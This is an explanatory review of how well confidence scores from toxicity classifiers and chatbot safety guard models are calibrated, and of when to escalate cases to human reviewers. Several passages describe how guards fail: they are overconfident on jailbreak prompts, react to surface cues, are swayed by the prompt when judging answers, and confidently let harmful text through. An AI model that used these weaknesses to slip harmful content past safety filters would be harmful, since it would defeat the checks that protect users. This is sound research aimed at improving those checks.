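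Kivlichan and colleagues found that sending uncertain comments to people for review gave a higher joint AUROC at every review share they tried, from 0.1% to 20%. On Wikipedia comments, choosing comments this way improved the result more than any change of model did. Overall, they reported an advantage of about 0.01 in joint AUROC and more than 30 percentage points in review efficiency.

The results are less clear for joint accuracy. On Wikipedia comments, sending reviewers the comments with the highest toxicity scores worked better than sending the most uncertain ones once people reviewed more than 10% of comments. On news comments, with the standard training objective, it became better at 5%. This is probably because these models wrongly flag harmless comments more often than they miss toxic ones. Reviewing everything with a high toxicity score corrects most of those false alarms, but a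 toxic comment that the model scores at p = 0.3 stays online.

The better strategy therefore depends on which mistakes matter more. A forum that mainly wants to avoid removing harmless comments has reason to review those that look toxic. If missing a toxic comment is worse, reviewing the uncertain ones is better. Neither strategy sends reviewers the toxic comments that the model confidently classifies as harmless. Kivlichan and colleagues also suggest sending reviewers a mixture of both kinds when only a person may remove a comment.

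The model that worked best with human reviewers was not the best calibrated one. Focal loss, a training objective that gives less weight to comments the model already classifies easily, considerably raised the joint AUROC on news comments, but it also raised plain BERT's expected calibration error (ECE) on them from 1.3% to 19.7%. Both can happen because review depends only on how the comments are ranked. Dropout sometimes had the highest review efficiency but never the highest joint AUROC, because the ensembles were better at recognizing toxic comments before any review.

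### A second reason to ask a person

A comment can need review even when the model is confident, because people may disagree about it. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) describes a system that takes this into account. The system is based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and works on news comments from the same source as the 2021 test.

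The system uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. The developers set the threshold on held-out comments so that the set contains the right label 90% of the time. If the set contains both "toxic" and "not toxic", the comment goes to a moderator. In addition, the model predicts how much annotators would disagree:

disagreement = 1 − 2 × |share of annotators who say "toxic" − 0.5|

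If 70 of 100 annotators call a comment toxic, its disagreement score is 1 − 2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.6. An even split scores the maximum of 1. Moderators choose a limit, and the system also sends them any comment for which the upper end of the predicted disagreement range exceeds that limit.

The model had mislabeled 35% to 42% of the comments that the system sent to moderators because it could not assign them a single label. Training the model to predict annotator disagreement as well made little difference to this share, called review efficiency. With the simplest conformal method, review efficiency was 40.8% without the extra training and between 40.8% and 42.0% with it. Villate-Castillo and colleagues tested only comments with at least ten annotators, and 39% of these were toxic. Review efficiency might be quite different on ordinary traffic, where far fewer comments are toxic.

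### When the reviewers are wrong

A reviewer who makes mistakes corrects some of the model's errors and spoils some of its right answers. Suppose a moderator reviews 100 comments, 40 of which the model got wrong, and makes a mistake on 10% of them. The moderator corrects 36 of the 40 errors and spoils six of the 60 right answers, a net gain of 30. If reviewers err equally often on both kinds of comment, the formula becomes:

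joint accuracy = model accuracy + review share × (review efficiency − reviewer error rate)

Review lowers accuracy as soon as the reviewers' error rate exceeds the review efficiency.

*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) summarizes two audits in which moderators judged comments from two large Reddit communities. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 23% of 222 comments in the first audit and 13% of 134 in the second. Their judgments also differed from what had actually happened to the comments 28% and 26% of the time, respectively.

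If each comment has one right answer, the rate at which two moderators disagree sets a lower limit on their error rate, because at least one of them must be wrong each time they disagree. A disagreement rate of 23% means that at least 11.5% of the individual judgments were wrong, and 13% means at least 6.5%. The real error rates would be higher if both moderators sometimes made the same mistake.

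The table applies these rates to a model that is 95% accurate. In one case, people review 5% of the comments, and the model got 40% of those wrong. In the other, they review 20% of the comments, and the model got 20% of those wrong.

| Reviewer error rate | Joint accuracy, 5% reviewed | Joint accuracy, 20% reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| 6.5% | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| 11.5% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
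| 25% | 95.8% | 94.0% |

With perfect reviewers, reviewing four times as many comments removes two thirds of the remaining errors. When reviewers have an error rate of 11.5%, it adds only 0.3 points, and at 25% it makes the system worse than the model alone. More review helps only as long as the model gets the additional comments wrong more often than the reviewers do.

The audits covered ordinary comments, and people may make more errors on those where a model is uncertain. In the experiments of Villate-Castillo and colleagues, annotators tended to disagree more about such comments (the correlation was about 0.28). Most comments in their data had a disagreement score between 0.4 and 0.8, meaning that 20% to 40% of the annotators went against the majority. If just one of these annotators reviewed the flagged comments, much or nearly all of the gain from a review efficiency of 41% would disappear.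 Trained moderators who share written rules should do better, but the simulations compare the model with a majority vote, while a real reviewer is usually one person.

Leibig and colleagues found a similar pattern in eye photographs. Doctors had labelled some patients as having one healthy eye and one diseased eye, which makes the diagnosis for the patient ambiguous. At one threshold, these patients accounted for almost 20% of the photographs referred and about 8% of those not referred.

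One remedy is to have several people judge the same case. Venire, a moderation system, predicts which cases a team would disagree on and recommends those for a vote. In simulations with a large set of toxicity labels, sending a third of the cases to a panel made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. Koshy and colleagues had to send 60% to get a similar result on a smaller set, in which paid online workers applied a real Reddit rule.

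A panel helps most when its members make mistakes independently. If each of three such moderators is wrong 11.5% of the time, the majority is wrong 3.7% of the time. A panel helps much less with disputed comments. When 70% of people would call a comment toxic, a random panel of three reaches the minority's verdict 22% of the time, compared with 30% for one person.

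## Can the confidence of chatbot safety filters be trusted?

A chatbot safety filter's confidence score can't be read as the probability that its verdict is correct. In published tests, most filters have been miscalibrated by about ten percentage points or more on average, and by far more on deliberate attacks. Their scores still give some indication of which verdicts are wrong, which helps in choosing cases to review. Nearly all of this evidence comes from generative filters. There seem to be no published calibration results for filters built on BERT-type models.

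### From "safe" and "unsafe" to a probability

A guard model classifies a chatbot's input or output as safe or unsafe. It can check the user's message before the chatbot answers (prompt classification) or the chatbot's answer before the user reads it (response classification). If it labels either one unsafe, the system refuses the request or withholds the answer. The guard runs separately from the chatbot, so it may still catch harmful text when someone has tricked the chatbot.

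Most recent guards are generative models with billions of parameters. Developers fine-tune them to read an instruction and a conversation and then write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before writing the verdict, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The guard's confidence comes from the logits of the two label words alone:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)]

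A softmax over logits of 3 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe" gives "unsafe" a probability of 88%. The calculation excludes all other words. If the model gave "unsafe" a probability of 4%, "safe" 1% and unrelated words the remaining 95%, the calculation would still give "unsafe" 80%.

An encoder-based filter doesn't need this step, because softmax over its two classes gives the probabilities directly.

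### Nine guards on twelve test sets

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) carried out the first broad audit of guard calibration in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. (This is not the Liu group that developed SNGP.) They tested nine generative guards on twelve public test sets. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. The highest average was about 28% for both prompts and responses.

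On one set of prompts, WildGuard and two versions of Meta's Llama Guard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% of the harmful prompts in that set but flagged only 4.4% of the harmless ones, so most of its mistakes were harmful prompts that it labeled safe.

The averages combine test sets with very different results. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on a set from OpenAI and 68.1% on prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Every prompt in the HarmBench set is harmful, so the ECE there can't be higher than the average probability the guard gave to "safe", which was therefore at least 68.1%. The guard caught half of the prompts, each with a probability of "safe" below 50%, so its average confidence in "safe" on the prompts it missed must have been at least 86%. Even if a person had reviewed every verdict below 80% confidence,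 at least three in ten of the missed prompts would have gone through unreviewed.

### Confidence under attack

The six guards that can classify prompts had an average ECE of 21% on ordinary test sets, but 51% on jailbreak prompts, in which attackers reword harmful requests to get past a chatbot's safeguards. For responses, the average hardly changed, from 21% to 20%. Liu and colleagues suspect that jailbreaking shifts prompts further from the guards' training data than it shifts responses. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause, since the ECE was high for both short and long jailbreak prompts.

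WildGuard classified the attack prompts well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. An F1 that high means at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If both figures come from the same predictions, at least 21 points of the ECE must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. A system that escalated WildGuard's uncertain verdicts under attack might therefore send people many cases that WildGuard had already classified correctly.

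Calibration also depends on which chatbot wrote the answer. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on answers from one chatbot and 37.3% on answers from another. Each group had only 33 to 69 answers, and small samples tend to inflate the ECE, so the true differences may be smaller. Still, an operator who replaces the chatbot should test the guard's calibration again.

### Two attempts at repair

Liu and colleagues first tried temperature scaling, which makes confidences less extreme without changing any verdict. They fitted the temperature on one set of 450 prompts and applied it to all the other sets. It lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine guards, but by at most 3.3 points.

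Fitting the temperature on labelled examples from the same kind of data worked better. With 100 such examples, the first Llama Guard's ECE on one set of prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% using the original temperature. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) found larger gains for six general-purpose language models that classified texts as harmful or harmless. Fitting the temperature on half of a mixed collection and testing it on the other half cut the ECE to between a sixth and just over a third of its original value. An operator can do the same with labelled examples from current traffic, but a new kind of attack may not resemble those examples.

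The second repair, contextual calibration, needs no labeled data. It gives the guard an input without content, such as a single space, and treats any difference between the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as bias. For a real input, it divides each label's probability by that label's probability for the blank input, then rescales the results to add up to one.

One way to correct a filter for bias is to divide its probabilities for a real prompt by its probabilities for a blank one, then rescale the results to sum to 1. WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5% on a blank prompt. If it gives a real prompt a 1% chance of being unsafe, dividing gives 0.01/0.005 = 2 for "unsafe" and 0.99/0.995, or about 1, for "safe". Rescaling raises the probability of "unsafe" to 67%, which changes the verdict from safe to unsafe. This probably does not remove a bias, because a blank prompt is harmless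 and 99.5% is a sensible answer.

Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six guards, by 0.2 to 2.9 points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% or less on the two sets that contain only harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's set, where most prompts are harmless. The correction may have made WildGuard classify almost every prompt as unsafe, which would explain both changes. On responses, contextual calibration worsened calibration for seven of the nine guards, and MD-Judge's average ECE almost tripled.

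*UniGuard* (2026) compares both methods with Thermometer, in which a second model predicts a suitable temperature for each task. In the 2024 audit, no recalibration method brought any guard's average ECE below 11% on either task.

### A guard that scores the text instead of the label

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, a guard that measures how well each label explains a text, whereas an ordinary guard predicts the label from the text. LLaDA-Guard is based on a masked-diffusion model, which learns to fill in blanked-out tokens and can generate text by filling them in step by step. Like BERT, it can use the words on both sides of each blank.

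To judge a prompt, LLaDA-Guard blanks out 15% of the tokens and measures how much probability the model gives to the original tokens, once with the label "unsafe" and once with "safe". It repeats this with three random selections of tokens and averages the results to estimate the following score:

s = ln p(text | unsafe) − ln p(text | safe)

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

If the text's log probability is −40 with the label "unsafe" and −42 with "safe", the score is 2 and the probability of "unsafe" is 88%.

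Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards. The table shows six of them. F1 is averaged over six test sets, and the calibration results are averaged over those six plus a seventh set of harmless prompts that look suspicious. Log loss is the average of −ln p(correct label), so it penalizes confident mistakes most heavily.

| Guard | F1 | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard, 8 billion parameters | 84.9 | 8.8% | 0.33 |
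| WildGuard | 84.8 | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard | 83.2 | 12.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 82.8 | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.1 | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.8 | 12.7% | 1.69 |

LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average ECE of all 13 guards, at 8.75%, and the highest F1. Qwen3Guard is better at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, but Lek and colleagues found that it made substantially more mistakes with over 90% confidence. NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than three times as high, which suggests that it makes some mistakes with extremely high confidence. A wrong verdict adds 2.3 to the total log loss at 90% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%.

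LLaDA-Guard's lead doesn't hold on OpenAI's prompts, where its ECE was 16.0%, compared with 7.1% for Llama Guard 3. Its 8.75% average also can't be compared directly with the averages in the 2024 audit, because the same Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 13.9% on OpenAI's prompts in that audit. And since the 8.75% covers several kinds of text, it doesn't show how well calibrated LLaDA-Guard is under deliberate attack.

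### Why an accurate guard can have poor confidence

A safety filter with a 50% threshold is equally correct whether it rates a harmful text 51% or 99.9% likely to be harmful. But training can keep raising the filter's confidence, as it did in Guo and colleagues' image classifier. A high F1 score is therefore weak evidence of how confident the filter is when it makes a mistake.

Surface cues can make this worse, as they can in encoders. A guard that reacts strongly to words about weapons or fraud may be just as confident when they appear in a harmless question. When Liu and colleagues replaced a blank prompt with the single word "unsafe", the first Llama Guard's probability for "safe" fell from 75.5% to 18.2%. Lek and colleagues showed prompts to several guards a piece at a time. In many ordinary guards, the probability of "unsafe" jumped from low to near certain after a short fragment, while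 LLaDA-Guard's probability changed more gradually.

Guards meant to judge a chatbot's answer can react to the prompt instead. Lek and colleagues paired the same harmless answers with harmless prompts and then with harmful ones. With the harmful prompts, the share of answers called unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It hardly changed for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate instructions for prompts and answers. Harmful prompts get harmful answers more often than harmless prompts do, so relying on the prompt may barely reduce accuracy on a typical test set, but it fails when the chatbot politely refuses a harmful prompt.

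Scoring the whole text may make a guard rely less on such cues, but the evidence that it improves calibration is incomplete. When Lek and colleagues had the same trained model predict the label directly, it classified less well on all five test sets they reported. They didn't report that version's calibration, so the training data or the underlying model could explain part of LLaDA-Guard's advantage in calibration.

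Sampling a guard's reasoning repeatedly is unlikely to reveal many of its mistakes. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) tested a guard that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Generating the reasoning again changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text. Its average F1 on text responses was 78.8, so it must have repeated most of its mistakes.

When a guard checks an answer that the chatbot is still writing, some uncertainty is unavoidable because the same opening can lead to a harmless or a harmful ending. *ProbGuard* (2026) trains a guard to estimate the probability of a harmful ending. It generates several continuations from the same point and uses the share that are unsafe as the training target. If three of ten are unsafe, the guard learns to output 0.3 instead of "safe" or "unsafe".

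### Filters built on encoders

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) reports the most detailed recent test of encoder-based filters. Jeon, Medler and colleagues fine-tuned two Ettin encoders, which belong to the same family as ModernBERT, on verdicts from a panel of seven other safety judges. They then tested the encoders on about 43,000 chatbot answers from benchmarks not used in training.

| Filter | F1 | Harmful cases missed | Precision |
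|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin, 150 million parameters | 0.547 | 42% | 52% |
| Ettin, 400 million | 0.449 | 15% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 0.385 | 66% | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.309 | 55% | 24% |

Both encoders had a higher F1 than the two Llama Guards, but the best prompted generative judge reached 0.767. The smaller encoder processed up to 245 conversations a second, compared with 1.3 for Llama Guard 4 on the same machine. The error rates are approximate because the test labels describe the original prompts, and nobody relabelled the individual answers.

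Jeon and colleagues describe the encoders' calibration as more stable, but they mean that the encoders flagged a more plausible share of answers. They don't report an ECE or compare confidence with accuracy. Their results give reason for caution about absolute scores, because a good ranking doesn't guarantee that a threshold will work on new data. The two encoders separated harmful from harmless answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.939 and 0.929. But when thresholds chosen on familiar data were applied to new data, the smaller encoder missed almost three times as many harmful cases as the larger one.

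The closest substitute for calibration results on encoder-based guards comes from comment moderation. BERT's ECE on news comments was just 1.3%, but toxic comments were so rare that a model calling every comment harmless with 97.5% confidence would have had an ECE of about zero. The result is also weak evidence of how well calibrated a filter would be when users try to evade it.

### A second model to check the guard

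Some commercial guards return only a verdict, and privacy rules may stop the operator from reading what users wrote. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested whether a separate model can estimate the chance that such a guard is right. This model reads the text and the guard's verdict but has no access to the guard's internal scores.

They used 13 datasets of harmful requests, attacks and harmless texts. To imitate unfamiliar traffic, they trained the second model on twelve datasets each time and tested it on the remaining one. The three guards were right 58% to 69% of the time. If the operator tolerated errors in 10% of the accepted verdicts, the best second model could accept about 360 of every 1,000 verdicts from Qwen3Guard, including about 36 mistakes, and send the other 640 elsewhere. With a tolerance of 20%, it could accept 600.

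Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because they come from error rates observed on the test data and carry no statistical guarantee. On the other hand, Qwen3Guard might do better on the kind of text it was built for. Several of the datasets contain instructions hidden in documents or emails, which a filter for harmful content may not be designed to catch.

The second model's probabilities were also poorly calibrated, with an ECE of at least 20.6% for every combination of model and guard. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend the second model for ranking verdicts and deciding which to accept, but not for estimating how accurate a guard is in use.

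A larger model, GPT-5.4, was also prompted to judge whether each verdict was right. On Qwen3Guard's verdicts, the best version of this judge was correct 79% of the time, while Qwen3Guard itself was right 68% of the time. Because there are only two possible verdicts, reversing every one that GPT-5.4 judged wrong would produce a guard that is right 79% of the time. An operator who can run the larger model on every text might therefore do better to use it as the guard.

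### Automatic blocking and escalation

Poor calibration affects automatic blocking first. If a safety filter gives most of its verdicts a confidence above 90%, requiring 90% confidence before blocking will prevent few wrong blocks. A stricter threshold may help, but only if the filter is less confident in its wrong verdicts than in its right ones.

The share of harmful texts also affects whether a filter's confidence can be trusted. Hu tested guards on collections in which about half of the items were harmful. WildGuard caught 89% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 13% of the harmless ones, so about 87% of its flags were right. If only one text in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. The real figure should be higher, since some of the harmless test items were chosen to look harmful. But confidence that is well calibrated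 on a balanced test can still be far too high for ordinary traffic.

LLaDA-Guard's formula also assumes that harmful and harmless texts are equally common. An operator who knows the true share of harmful texts can correct for this by adding the natural logarithm of the odds that a text is harmful to the score. If one text in 1,000 is harmful, the correction lowers a score of 2 to −4.9 and the probability from 88% to 0.7%. Attackers can change the share of harmful texts at any time, so the correction needs regular updating.

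Escalation has a different weakness, because it depends on the guard having low confidence. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) describes a small filter for Bangla prompts, based on counts of words and letter sequences. It refuses a prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 43%. Otherwise, it marks the prompt for review if no class has a probability above 55%, and allows the rest. The filter would therefore allow, without review, a prompt with probabilities of 56% for "safe", 42% for "unsafe" and 2% for "sensitive but safe". If each kind of mistake is as bad as in the earlier filter example, the system should allow only prompts with less than a 1% chance of being harmful.

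In tests, the filter's main problem was refusing harmless prompts written in dialect or informal spelling. Prompts marked for review also received a fixed refusal or a request for clarification, because no person was available to check them. Marking prompts for review can therefore make a chatbot less useful to people whose writing differs from the training data, while harmful text that the filter confidently labels "safe" still goes unchecked.

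Choosing the filter with the lowest ECE would not solve this. Among the five general-purpose models that Hu ranked, OLMo had the lowest ECE, at 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Gemma had a higher ECE, at 16.8%, but missed 7.5%. When Hu removed the lowest-confidence half of the verdicts, the error rate on the rest was 24.7% for OLMo and 8.4% for Gemma.
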